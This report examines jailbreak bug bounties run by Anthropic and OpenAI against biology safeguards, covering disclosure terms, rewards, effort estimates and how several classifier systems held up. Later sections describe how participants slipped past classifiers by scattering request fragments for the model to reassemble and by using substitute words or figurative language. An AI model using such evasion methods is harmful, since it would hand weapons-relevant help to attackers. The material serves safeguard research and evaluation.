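Under Anthropic's published rules, participants may disclose two things and need the company's permission to disclose almost anything else. OpenAI described its terms for the GPT-5.5 bounty of April 2026 in a single line, the same one it used for both 2025 bounties. The table compares that line with Anthropic's rules of March 2026. The signed agreements may contain further terms.

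| Information | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| That the program exists | Participants may disclose it | OpenAI announced it publicly |
| That a person took part | The participant may disclose it | Not mentioned |
| Prompts, jailbreaks and other findings | Confidential, even after a repair | Confidential |
| The model's answers | Confidential under a general clause | Confidential |
| Target questions | Confidential | Not mentioned separately |
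| Details of the models and safeguards | Confidential | Not mentioned separately |
| Names of other participants | Confidential | Not mentioned separately |
| Communications with the developer | Confidential under a general clause | Confidential |

The rule on repaired flaws is stricter than the norm in software security, where researchers can often publish a flaw once the company has fixed it. Publishing builds a researcher's reputation and lets other companies look for the same flaw. Neither developer's published terms set a date after which participants may describe what they found.

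Anthropic may also indefinitely use, store, share and publish the data participants send, for safety research, model development and related purposes, and it owes them nothing further for doing so. These rights cover formal reports and data sent to Anthropic's products in connection with the program, so they appear to include failed attempts.

Anthropic has used such data both in the study of how much ability jailbroken models lose and in work by Cunningham and colleagues, who compared classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges written by red teamers. They used only exchanges from people whose data had never been used to train the classifiers, which implies that other red teamers' data had been. For the last two systems in their paper, Anthropic added explicit terms on data storage and use and required participants to document how they had developed their attacks.

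The terms are one-sided. Anthropic may publish a participant's method, but the person who invented it may not describe it without permission.

### The case for secrecy

The case for secrecy is strongest for the model's answers. A successful report contains detailed answers to questions about weapons, and publishing them would cause the harm the safeguards are meant to prevent. The rubrics are sensitive for the same reason.

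Keeping the prompts secret gives Anthropic time to repair its system. Secrecy can still matter after a repair, because the repair may be incomplete or the same method might work against another company's model. The concern about other companies' models applies more to a method that works widely than to one that exploits a fault in a single system.

Once the questions are public, they are less useful as a test, because participants could prepare attacks for each one before joining and a developer could tune its classifiers to them, deliberately or not.

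Anthropic also kept the program small so that it could give quick feedback. That is a reason to limit the number of participants, but not to restrict what they say. A company could admit 200 people, answer them all quickly and still let them publish general conclusions once it has fixed the flaws they found.

Secrecy is also less useful when the methods are already easy to find, like the combinations of simple public techniques described in AI Frontiers, because an attacker who can combine these gains little from reading a participant's report. It is more useful for elaborate methods against well-defended systems, particularly methods that took an expert many hours to develop.

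### The case against secrecy

Participants are among the few outsiders who know the questions, the grading and the developer's responses, but they may not discuss them. Readers therefore depend on the developer to report the results fairly. Anthropic has chosen to publish findings that reflect badly on its tests, including the success of the outside experts and the useless answers that passed its grader, but its participants could not have published these findings without its consent.

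Testing by government institutes and other outside organizations provides some independent evidence, but it does not show whether the developer judged bounty reports fairly. To argue publicly that a rejected report deserved to pass, a participant would have to describe the question, the answer and the messages exchanged with the developer, all of which are confidential.

The same restrictions help explain why first-hand accounts are hard to find. Participants in Anthropic's program may say that they took part, but they need permission to describe what they did or how Anthropic treated them. Most of what the public knows about their experience comes from Anthropic's papers. During the 2024 program, 69 participants answered a survey about the hours they spent, and Anthropic paid $50 per response regardless of the number reported. Participants also told Anthropic which techniques they used,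 and some had developed their attacks with help from other language models. Sharma and colleagues summarize these replies, but a summary by the organizer is a poor substitute for participants' own views on whether the feedback was useful or the grading fair.

Much of the information about how the program works would be of little use to an attacker. Participants could report how long they waited for a reply, whether they understood the rules and how often they disagreed with a grade without revealing any prompts or answers. The danger of the material justifies keeping the attacks secret, but it is a weak reason to withhold these other details.

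NDAs can also keep findings from reaching other developers. A researcher who finds a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's program needs Anthropic's consent to show it to OpenAI, even if it works on ChatGPT too. An academic who discovers a general weakness in language models would also need the company's permission to publish it, though it could be an important scientific result. Some researchers may decide not to join for this reason.

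Anthropic itself is free to share the findings, and it has taken steps toward sharing cybersecurity jailbreaks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the company is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a framework for rating jailbreaks. It also promised to share newly discovered jailbreaks and patterns of abuse quickly, as part of its expanded work with the US government. These commitments followed the dispute over Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the article does not mention reports from the closed biology program.

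The rating framework could also help a developer decide how long to keep a finding secret. According to El lado del mal, its ratings depend on how widely known a technique is, how easily someone could turn it into an automated tool, and how many new capabilities it opens up. A developer could disclose a well-known method that is hard to automate sooner than a new one that anyone could run as a program. The closed bounties' published terms don't make this distinction.

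### Researchers without an invitation

Selection also affects who has permission to test. A researcher who tries to extract weapons information from a commercial model without an invitation may break the developer's terms of use, and could lose their account or face legal action. In computer security, many companies offer a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules.

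Participants in Anthropic's program have part of this protection, because the company gives them the alias for authorized red teaming. The program's public rules contain no explicit promise about legal action, although the signed agreement may. Rejected applicants do not get even the authorization.

People outside the programs can still report what they find. In its 2024 call, Anthropic gave an email address for reporting safety problems in its released models and asked for enough detail to reproduce them. It has since added the HackerOne channel for Fable 5, and The Decoder reports that it is setting up a team to monitor its submission channels around the clock. OpenAI's *Safety bug bounty* excludes jailbreaks, so a researcher has to be admitted to the private program to earn a reward from OpenAI for a universal biology jailbreak.

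A reporting channel is useful only if researchers feel safe using it. To show that a jailbreak works, they usually have to admit that they attacked the model. Without a safe harbor, cautious researchers may keep quiet, and those less concerned about the rules may post the method anonymously.

A safe harbor for biology jailbreaks is harder to design than one for ordinary software flaws. A researcher testing a website can often use a test account and stop before opening anyone's private files, but one testing a biology safeguard has to ask for dangerous information and may receive some if the attack succeeds. The developer cannot easily tell from the queries whether the person wants to report the flaw or build a weapon, so if anyone could claim protection afterwards, a malicious user could too.

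Advance registration would reduce this problem, because the developer would know who was testing and from which account. Anthropic and OpenAI already register the people they admit. They could extend the same permission to more researchers without offering all of them rewards, rubrics or detailed feedback, or letting any of them publish dangerous answers. The companies would then have more people to vet and more attack traffic to monitor.

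## Setting the rewards

Both developers have raised their top rewards since their first programs, Anthropic from $15,000 to $35,000 and OpenAI from $25,000 to $50,000. Anthropic pays for each report according to how much the attack achieves, whereas OpenAI started with a prize for the first success. These payment rules affect what participants look for, when they submit it and how soon they stop looking.

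### What the programs have offered

| Start | Program | Top reward | Other payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic, unreleased classifiers | Up to $15,000 per report | Less for answering fewer questions |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Up to $25,000 per verified universal jailbreak | Less for answering fewer questions |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic, standing program | Up to $35,000 per novel universal jailbreak (as of March 2026) | Sliding scale based on detail and accuracy |
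| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak | $10,000 for the first team to answer all ten questions with several prompts; smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
| August–September 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak | Same as for ChatGPT agent |
| April 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, raised to $50,000 on 9 July | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
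| July 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later models | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |

In July 2025, OpenAI reserved its $25,000 prize for a single prompt that worked on every question. The $10,000 prize was for answering all the questions with several prompts, which is a different threat because a real attacker can switch prompts between questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) kept both prizes, but OpenAI dropped the $10,000 prize for GPT-5.5. A team that uses several prompts to answer all the questions is now eligible only for a discretionary award.

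OpenAI doubled the reward on 9 July 2026 and applied the increase to GPT-5.5, which had 18 days of testing left. It also stopped describing the money as a prize for the first universal jailbreak. The new wording suggests that several people could each earn $50,000, but OpenAI does not say so explicitly. A prize for only the first success would work poorly for a standing program, because participants would have little reason to keep trying once someone had won it.

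Neither company appears to have announced another change to these sums by early November 2026.

### Paying for each report or for the first success

Suppose ten equally skilled teams each spend 50 hours on a bounty, and each has a 20 percent chance of finding a universal jailbreak. If the bounty pays $25,000 for every success, each team earns $5,000 on average. If it pays only for the first success, the average falls to about $2,200 for the same 50 hours of work, because two or more teams will often succeed.

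A first-success prize caps the developer's cost and gives participants a reason to report a jailbreak quickly. However, the developer may learn about only one weakness, because a team that finds a different universal jailbreak later has no promise of payment, and teams that hear of a winner may stop looking. Competing for a single prize also discourages teams from sharing ideas, even where the rules would allow it.

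Anthropic's scale avoids some of this waste because one participant's success does not use up the reward for everyone else. But both Anthropic's 2024 announcement and its 2026 rules offer the top reward for "novel" jailbreaks, so someone who independently finds an attack that Anthropic already has may earn less or nothing. Participants cannot easily avoid this because they do not see one another's reports. Anthropic has not published a test for novelty. A strict test would deny people payment for honest duplicates, while a loose one would let them file small variations of one attack as separate reports.

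Anthropic's scale also gives people a reason to submit partial results. Someone whose method works on five questions can get paid, while under OpenAI's terms the same person can only hope for an award of unknown size. Partial reports are useful to a developer because they reveal weaknesses that someone else might build on. Paying for them can also divert effort from the main task, because a participant may earn more per hour from several narrow attacks than from a long attempt at a universal one.

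The two designs are more alike in practice than their terms suggest. In its standing program, Anthropic also judges reports by its "sole criteria and discretion", and neither company publishes what it pays for a given number of answers. Confidentiality rules make it hard for participants to compare awards, so they have to trust the company to treat similar reports alike.

If rewards are rising, participants may also hold back a finding because they expect the developer to offer more next year. OpenAI addressed this problem in its ordinary security program. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the company applied its new rates to reports still awaiting a payment decision and promised to pay the difference on bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days. OpenAI's July announcement about the biology bounty contains no such promise.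 Holding back a jailbreak is risky anyway, because an update to the classifiers may break it or another participant may report it first.

Anthropic also invites reports of universal biology jailbreaks that people find on social media and public forums, but its May 2025 announcement lists no reward for them. If Anthropic paid for these reports, someone could post a jailbreak anonymously and then claim the reward for finding it.

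### Rewarding detail as well as breadth

The 2024 program paid nothing extra for detail beyond the pass mark, according to Sharma and colleagues. A participant who had passed four questions was therefore better off working on a fifth than turning the first four answers into instructions someone could follow.

Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000 before testing the last two of the four systems in its 2026 paper (Cunningham et al.). It also paid more for universal attacks, paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions, and multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each additional strong pass.

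Shifting money toward universal attacks gives participants much more reason to keep going after a partial success. The paper does not give the payment scale, but an invented example with a maximum of $35,000 for eight questions shows the effect. If the reward rises in equal steps, an attack that answers six questions earns $26,250, and answering the last two adds $8,750. If the reward rises with the square of the number answered, six questions earn about $19,700 and the last two add about $15,300.

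The steeper scale also makes the work riskier. Someone who doubts that any method will work on all eight questions may give up earlier, since a partial result pays less. The last questions may also be the hardest, so even the larger bonus may not cover the extra time.

The 1.05 multiplier is a smaller incentive, since one more strong pass adds only $1,000 to a $20,000 reward. If the multipliers compound and all eight answers earn one, the reward rises by about 48 percent. A participant who has already found a universal attack could earn a substantial bonus by improving every answer, but has little reason to spend days on any single one.

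Nobody can tell from the published results how well the new payments worked, because Anthropic changed other parts of the program at the same time and the participants were attacking different safeguards.

### What participants earned

Anthropic paid $95,000 in the 2024 program, including almost $3,000 for survey responses. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants worked 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. That works out to about $20 an hour, or $13 to $29 across the interval, and about $520 for each of the 183 active participants. These averages are calculated from Anthropic's totals, and the company did not publish them. The true hourly figure may be somewhat higher, because the hours are estimated from participants' own reports and they may have overstated their time.

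An average also doesn't show how unevenly a bounty pays. Anthropic has not published how it divided the money, but its totals rule out the simplest scale, a flat $1,500 for each of the ten questions. Nine reports gave passing answers to at least seven questions. At that rate, those nine would have earned at least $94,500, more than the roughly $92,000 left after the surveys. Other reports with fewer passing answers would have raised the total further. Partial results must therefore have earned less than a proportional share, unless Anthropic reduced or refused payment for some of the nine.

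Neither company appears to have published a payout total for a closed bounty since then, but the 2026 paper allows an estimate of what successful participants could have earned. On the first of its four systems, participants found four attacks that passed on every question, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. At $25,000 per attack, the lowest maximum Anthropic offered in these programs, they would have earned about $930 an hour. The one such attack on the next system took 100 hours, which would have earned $250 an hour. These hours may leave out time that the same people spent on ideas that failed.

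The return was far lower for everyone else. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the fourth system and found one high-risk vulnerability. That attack did not pass on all eight questions, so it probably earned less than the maximum. Even if Anthropic had paid the full $35,000, participants would have averaged about $20 an hour, not counting any smaller awards. The top reward had more than doubled since 2024, but the safeguards had become harder to beat, so average pay had not necessarily improved.

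### Comparison with prices for software flaws

OpenAI's rewards offer the closest comparison, since one company sets all the prices. Pogorelec reports that a critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* describes an earlier increase in the limit for exceptional findings, which had been $20,000. The company's public safety bounty pays at most $7,500, according to the journalist Tom Quinn.

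A universal biology jailbreak can therefore earn more from OpenAI than most critical software flaws, but only half the base reward for an exceptional flaw. This suggests that OpenAI considers such a jailbreak a serious finding. The comparison doesn't show whether $50,000 is enough, because finding jailbreaks and finding software flaws differ in ways that affect the price.

A security researcher can look for many kinds of flaws across a company's products, and may earn several smaller rewards without finding a critical flaw. OpenAI's security program also has a five-tier loyalty scheme that gives regular contributors larger bonuses. In a jailbreak bounty, however, every participant attacks the same safeguards with the same few questions, and most can expect to find nothing that qualifies for the top reward.

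A software company's bounty may have to compete with brokers and governments, which buy exploits for widely used software. There appears to be no comparable open market for jailbreaks that produce weapons information, and most people skilled enough to find one would not sell it to a terrorist. An AI developer's bounty competes mainly with other uses of the researcher's time, such as ordinary security work or public contests like the Gray Swan arena that Kahn describes.

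Companies also bear a smaller share of the harm from a missed jailbreak than from a missed security flaw. If attackers steal customer data from ChatGPT, OpenAI faces lost business and perhaps lawsuits, so it has a financial reason to pay well for reports of such flaws. If someone uses a jailbreak to help build a biological weapon, most of the harm falls on the public. A company that sets rewards according to its own likely losses could therefore pay less for jailbreak reports than they are worth to society.

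### Whether the rewards attract the best attackers

A skilled professional has to consider the chance of earning nothing. Suppose a security consultant could earn $150 an hour elsewhere and expects a universal jailbreak to take 100 hours. The attempt would cost $15,000 in lost income. To break even, the consultant needs a 60 percent chance of success if the reward is $25,000, 43 percent if it is $35,000, and 30 percent if it is $50,000. Few people could expect odds that good against a system that nearly everyone has failed to break.

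Money is only one motive. Some participants enjoy the challenge, want early access to a new system or hope to build a reputation, although the confidentiality rules limit what they can show for their work. The same sum is worth more to a student, or to someone in a country with low wages, than to a well-paid consultant. Bounties can therefore attract talented people whom a consultancy would never have hired, and the average hourly rate is a poor guide to how good the best of them are.

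Rewards alone may not bring in every attack that skilled people can find. Anthropic was offering bounty participants up to $35,000 when expert red teamers outside the bounty beat its third system with attacks that the offer had not brought in. A larger reward might not have changed the result, because the experts also relied on automated tools.

A developer could instead pay selected experts for their time, whether or not they succeed. This removes most of their financial risk, so they can reasonably spend weeks on a method that may fail. But a fixed fee gives them less reason to finish a difficult attack, so the developer might combine it with a bonus for a universal jailbreak.

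The size of the reward matters most when nobody wins it, because the developer can then cite the result as evidence that its safeguards are strong, even if the best attackers decided the reward was not worth their time.

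## Anthropic's 2024 program: effort, results and limits

No one in Anthropic's 2024 program found an attack that the company accepted as a universal jailbreak. The significance of that result depends on how hard the participants tried, what they attacked and what counted as success. Sharma and colleagues published enough about all three for outsiders to judge the program as an experiment.

### What the participants attacked

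Anthropic ran the test for two months on the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by a prototype of Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic made the prototype's input and output classifiers by further training the same model. After each token (a word or part of a word) of an answer, the output classifier estimated how likely the full answer was to be harmful, and the system stopped the answer once the estimate passed a set threshold.

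Participants had to use one method to get answers to ten CBRN questions, and each answer had to earn at least half the unguarded model's average rubric score. Anthropic had also invited cybersecurity jailbreaks, but none of the ten questions covered that field, so the results apply only to CBRN.

Sharma and colleagues report no comparison group. If similar people had attacked the same model without classifiers, for the same rewards, the difference in hours would have shown how much work the classifiers added. The available evidence is indirect and comes mainly from a test in which Anthropic reran participants' prompts on less protected versions of the system.

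### How Anthropic estimated the hours

Anthropic's logs recorded when participants sent queries, but not how long they worked between them. To calculate hours worked, the company divided time into slots of equal length and counted a whole slot as working time if the participant sent at least one query in it.

The estimate depends heavily on slot length. The table gives it for four slot lengths, using an invented log in which a participant sends queries at 10:05, 10:20, 10:50 and 14:10.

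| Slot length | Active slots | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 | 1 hour |
| 30 minutes | 3 | 1.5 hours |
| 1 hour | 2 | 2 hours |
| 2 hours | 2 | 4 hours |

If the participant says they worked for two hours, one-hour slots fit best. Anthropic pooled 69 survey respondents and chose the slot length that brought their estimated total hours closest to the total they had reported. It then applied that length to everyone's logs.

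The estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000" hours that Anthropic usually cites is the low end of this interval, rounded down.

To find the interval, Sharma and colleagues resampled the survey responses 100,000 times to see how much the estimate varied. They also tested the method on people it had not been fitted to, running 1,000 trials in which they fitted the slot length to 45 respondents and used it to predict the total hours for the other 24. The predictions were much less accurate than the resampling had suggested. To capture the reported total in 90 percent of trials, they had to widen the range until it covered 99.9 percent of the resampled estimates. The wide final interval reflects this correction.

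Automated scripts could have inflated the estimate of hours spent, since a script can keep sending queries while its owner does something else. Excluding queries that arrived much faster than anyone had typed by hand changed the estimate by less than 150 hours.

The interval does not account for people overstating their hours, because Anthropic used the same self-reports to fit the slot length and to check it. If respondents overstated their time by 25 percent, the best estimate would fall to about 3,800 hours and the interval to roughly 2,600 to 5,900. An overstatement of just over 8 percent would bring the low end below 3,000. The flat payment per survey response removed one reason to exaggerate, but people can still misremember, or count an evening when they were only half working. The estimate could also be too low, because Anthropic's logs do not record time spent planning an attack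 or developing it on another company's model. The estimate includes that time only if respondents counted it.

Even if the estimated total of 4,720 hours is accurate, it is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would withstand one persistent attacker. It averages about 26 hours for each of the 183 active participants. Someone who works on a single system for months can build on earlier attempts, whereas most of these participants presumably started from scratch and repeated one another's early mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues report 100 hours of work for the one attack that passed on every question against their second system. If the total is right, at most 47 participants could have worked that long, and the real number was probably much smaller.

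### What they found

Participants filed 113 reports. Seventeen were not applicable, nine were on the wrong subject and two had been replaced by resubmissions, which left 85 for analysis. None of these answered all ten questions at half the unguarded model's level of detail, though nine answered more than six.

Sharma and colleagues also counted only the answers that fully matched the detail of the unguarded model's answers. No report contained qualifying answers to more than five of the ten questions. When they combined each person's reports, to allow for attackers who switch methods, the most successful participant had six.

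Whether these figures mean that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends partly on the definition. Sharma and colleagues define one as a method that works on "the vast majority" of questions in a field. Cunningham and colleagues, restating that definition a year later, require only a majority. Under the looser wording, all nine reports with answers to at least seven questions would qualify at half detail, but none would at full detail. The half-detail count probably overstates how well the attacks worked, because many answers of little use passed. Still, the nine reports show that participants could get well past halfway on the scale used to pay them.

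Some well-known universal jailbreaks work on models without classifiers even though they leave the harmful request explicit, but none of the successful reports relied on them. This is better evidence that the classifiers made a difference than the lack of a complete success, which could also have resulted from low effort or a hard question.

Finding no universal jailbreaks is still consistent with a fairly high rate of discovery. If participants find them at a constant average rate per hour, finding none in 4,720 hours rules out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate above about one per 1,600 hours. If the true effort was 3,242 hours, the limit is about one per 1,100 hours. The constant rate is a simplification, since a few talented people probably account for most of the chance of success. Under that assumption, a crowd ten times the size, working under the same conditions, could find dozens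 without contradicting the 2024 result.

### The report that seemed to succeed

One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. When Anthropic investigated, it found an error in how it had deployed the classifiers. After the output classifier flagged an answer, participants could still receive up to 128 more tokens, or about 100 English words. Sharma and colleagues did not count the report as a success, because the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text and the fault was in the software that should have then stopped the answer.

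This is reasonable if the aim is to compare classifiers, but an attacker would still have had the answers. The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak is therefore true of the classifiers but not quite true of the system participants were using. Sharma and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the deployment as well as the classifiers, and the bounty was well suited to doing so. A test that ran the classifiers separately on stored conversations would have recorded a correct block and missed the leak.

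Some harmful text can reach the user even when the software works, because an output classifier has to see part of an answer before it can judge it. Sharma and colleagues measured this on a later system built to block chemical weapons content. They took 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, cut off each blocked answer where the output classifier would have stopped it, and had a language model judge the text the user would have seen. That text was harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17 percent.

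### Running the attacks again

Anthropic ran a random tenth of participants' prompts on an unguarded model and on versions of the system with more layers of protection. Refusal training lowered the share of passing answers from about 16 percent to about 14 percent. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2 percent, and using both classifiers to 0.5 percent.

Refusal training probably did so little because participants had written their prompts for a model that already had it. They also knew about the classifiers and had been trying to evade them, but the classifiers still stopped most of the attacks that got past the model's own refusals. The low starting figure of 16 percent means most of the sampled prompts would have failed on any system. The useful comparison is between 14 percent and 0.5 percent, a 28-fold reduction.

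That comparison also helps show that the prototype's 44 percent refusal rate doesn't by itself explain how it stopped attacks. A filter that blocked 44 percent of prompts at random would have cut the success rate only from 14 percent to about 8 percent. The classifiers were clearly separating attacks from ordinary requests, though they were far too strict for a commercial product.

Anthropic ran the same prompts on improved classifiers, which would have refused about 1.74 percent of ordinary traffic, and even fewer attacks succeeded. The result is encouraging, but Sharma and colleagues warn that it may not be representative because nobody wrote the prompts to attack the improved system. Participants attacking it would have noticed which prompts failed and changed them.

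### The refusal rate, the pay and the questions

A refusal rate of 44 percent makes a classifier harder to attack because it blocks borderline requests that a more lenient system would answer. It also gives attackers less useful feedback, since even a harmless prompt may fail. Participants found four attacks that passed on every question against a later system. That system also had separate input and output classifiers, but Cunningham and colleagues had tuned it to refuse only about 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations. The guarded model, the questions and the rewards had also changed, so the refusal rate may not explain the whole difference, but it probably contributed a good deal to the 2024 result.

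The public contest of February 2025 tested a more usable successor to the prototype. Participants spent about 3,700 hours in total, by Anthropic's estimate, and one team found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions one universal jailbreak found in a bug bounty on the first generation of classifiers. This appears to refer to the public contest rather than the closed program.

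Anthropic paid nothing extra for detail beyond the pass mark, so participants had no reason to go further. The full-detail results therefore don't measure what they could have done.

The fixed list of questions could bias the result either way. Participants knew all ten from the start and could adapt a method to them, so an attack that passed might have failed on the next question in a real project. But someone carrying out a real project would not need answers to these particular ten questions. They could ask about a failed attempt, describe what went wrong and try again, or use other sources for the parts the model refused to explain. Sharma and colleagues also point out that they tested only a chatbot. The results may not carry over to a model that uses tools and works on a task by itself.

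### From ten questions to a whole process

To relate these results to actual harm, Sharma and colleagues use a simple model of a scientific process with N steps, all of which must succeed. They assume a person completes a step 95 percent of the time if the AI's answer is as detailed as an unguarded model's, 50 percent of the time if it has half the detail, and 5 percent otherwise.

With an unguarded model, the chance of completing all N steps is 0.95 multiplied by itself N times, or 0.95^N. For the guarded system, Sharma and colleagues use their best participant, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. They assume that an attacker has a 60 percent chance of a fully detailed answer at each step and a 40 percent chance of a half-detailed one. The chance of completing a step is then:

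0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

For a ten-step process, the unguarded model gives a 60 percent chance of success (0.95^10) and the guarded one about 7 percent (0.77^10), an eightfold reduction. The reduction factor grows quickly as the process gets longer.

| Steps | Success with the unguarded model | Success with the guarded model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77 percent | 27 percent | 3-fold |
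| 10 | 60 percent | 7 percent | 8-fold |
| 20 | 36 percent | 0.5 percent | 67-fold |
| 50 | 8 percent | 0.0002 percent | 36,000-fold |

For 50 steps, Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction of about 100,000-fold, based on random cases drawn from the model. The table's figure is smaller, probably because the table gives averages, and a few lucky attackers raise the average well above the typical case.

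The paper calls the model illustrative and considers its inputs cautious because they come from the best of more than a hundred participants, who had feedback that a real attacker would lack. But small changes to the inputs have enormous effects over 50 steps. If an attacker got fully detailed answers 90 percent of the time instead of 60, the reduction would be about 11-fold instead of 36,000-fold. One person's results on ten questions are not enough to distinguish reliably between such cases.

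The assumption that steps are independent matters even more. Suppose 60 percent of attackers have a method that always gets fully detailed answers, and the other 40 percent have one that always gets half-detailed answers. The average chance of completing a step is still 77 percent. Over 50 steps, however, the first group does as well as it would with an unguarded model, so the safeguards reduce total successes by only 40 percent. A universal jailbreak is dangerous because once it works on some steps, it is likely to work on the rest. The example is extreme, and the 2024 results do not fit it, because even the best participant's answers varied in quality from question to question. The true figure for a given attacker probably lies between the two calculations.

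*The multiple stage fallacy*, an essay by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, criticizes this kind of reasoning, in which a forecaster divides an event into many stages, gives each a probability and multiplies them into a very small number. In a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky says that the forecaster should estimate the probability of each later stage assuming that all the earlier ones succeeded. Someone who has already completed 30 difficult steps probably has a better jailbreak or more skill than the average attacker, so their chance at step 31 should be higher than 77 percent.

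People can also retry a failed step, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. If everyone gets one more independent attempt at each failed step, the chance of completing a step rises to about 94.7 percent with the guarded model and 99.75 percent with the unguarded one. The reduction over 50 steps then falls from 36,000-fold to about 13-fold. This calculation favors the attacker, because a novice may not notice the failure until much later, and asking the same model again may produce the same mistake. An unnoticed early error can also ruin every later step, so dependence between steps does not always help the attacker.

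A laboratory trial gives some idea of how novices fare in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to carry out tasks that model part of the work of producing a virus. Roughly half could use the internet and leading AI models without safety classifiers, while the rest had only the internet. Everyone could attempt a task as often as they liked. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the three central tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

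The 95 percent assumption looks much too high for work of this kind. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across four tasks, including the three central ones. If people completed each step 95 percent of the time, about 32 percent would complete all 22, even without repeated attempts. The steps in the trial need not match those in Sharma and colleagues' model, but the gap is large. Difficulty also varied by task. Nearly 69 percent of the AI group completed the cell culture task, while participants struggled with a task in which the AI models often supplied incorrect genetic sequences. Hong and colleagues analyzed the combined results with a statistical model that let skill differ from person to person, so it did not treat one participant's results on different tasks as independent.

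If laboratory work is equally hard for everyone, it reduces the chance of success by the same proportion with and without safeguards, so the ratio in the table stays the same and the safeguards are no less effective. More seriously, Sharma and colleagues compare the guarded model only with an unguarded one, not with the internet alone. Safeguards can prevent only the harm that the AI would have added to what people can already do with the internet. In the trial, that addition was too small to detect in the final results, although participants with AI got further through most of the steps. The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit, and it used models from mid-2025, so newer models might help novices more.

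Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a method that includes this comparison and also uses red teamers' hours. For each red teamer, the developer plots the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards. The developer then combines these curves with estimates of how long a harmful project would take and how much time novices would be willing to spend on one. Finally, it subtracts the risk that would exist if nobody had access to the AI.

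This would make better use of a bounty's results than a single total does. Two systems that both withstand 4,720 hours of attacks may still differ greatly if attackers can get half the answers from one within a day and almost none from the other. Anthropic might be able to draw rough curves of this kind from its 2024 logs and reports, but outsiders cannot draw them from the published totals. The method also depends on expert guesses about how long would-be attackers would persist. A bounty cannot show this, because its participants stop when the work no longer seems worth the reward.

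## Anthropic's programs since 2025: comparing four safeguard systems

After the 2024 program, Anthropic kept redesigning its classifiers and had bounty participants attack the new versions. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published the results for four systems using one common measure, so readers can try to compare the designs, which the 2024 program did not allow.

### The four systems and their results

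The oldest system, called the older pair below, follows the 2024 design, with one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. The exchange classifier is a single model that reads the prompt and the answer together. The two-stage system screens everything with a small exchange classifier and sends suspicious cases to a larger one. The production system instead screens with a detector that reads the guarded model's internal state.

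The table shows the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that passed for at least six of the eight questions. It also shows the number per thousand queries, because some systems received far more queries than others.

| System | Model guarded | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Found per thousand queries | Attacks that passed on all eight questions | Reported time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
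| Older pair | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 | 27 hours on average for those four |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 1 | 100 hours for that one |
| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | None at close to full detail | 33 hours on average for all five |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 | 30 hours |

For the two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues say only that no attack drew answers to all eight questions with about as much detail as an unguarded model gives. An answer needs only half that detail to pass, so one of the five attacks may have passed on every question. For the production system, they say no attack passed on every question.

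### Why the older pair failed

Anthropic reports that in its own tests, the first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. But bounty participants can study a system and look for attacks it cannot detect, and each of the two first-generation classifiers checked only part of the exchange.

The input classifier checked the prompt before the model wrote anything. Participants got past it by scattering pieces of a request through harmless material and having the model reassemble them. The output classifier checked the answer without the prompt, so participants got past it by having the model use substitute words or figurative language that looked harmless without the instructions.

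Better training could have fixed only some of this. Many disguises, such as standard codes, can be read without the prompt, and a classifier can learn to spot them. But if the meaning of an answer depends on the prompt, a classifier that sees only the answer will miss it, however well it is trained.

### Reading the prompt and the answer together

The exchange classifier first reads the prompt alone, as the old input classifier did. As the model answers, the classifier reads each new portion of the answer together with the prompt and can stop the answer partway. A scattered request is easier to recognize once the model starts to put it together, and a substitute word is easier to catch when the classifier has read the instruction to use it.

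The change required no special training. Anthropic had its existing input classifier, a modified version of Claude Haiku 3.5, read the answers too. The older pair of classifiers used a smaller model for the answers, so the new arrangement cost about 50 percent more to run. Anthropic could have kept the output classifier as an additional layer but tested the simpler version without it.

### Screening first, then checking

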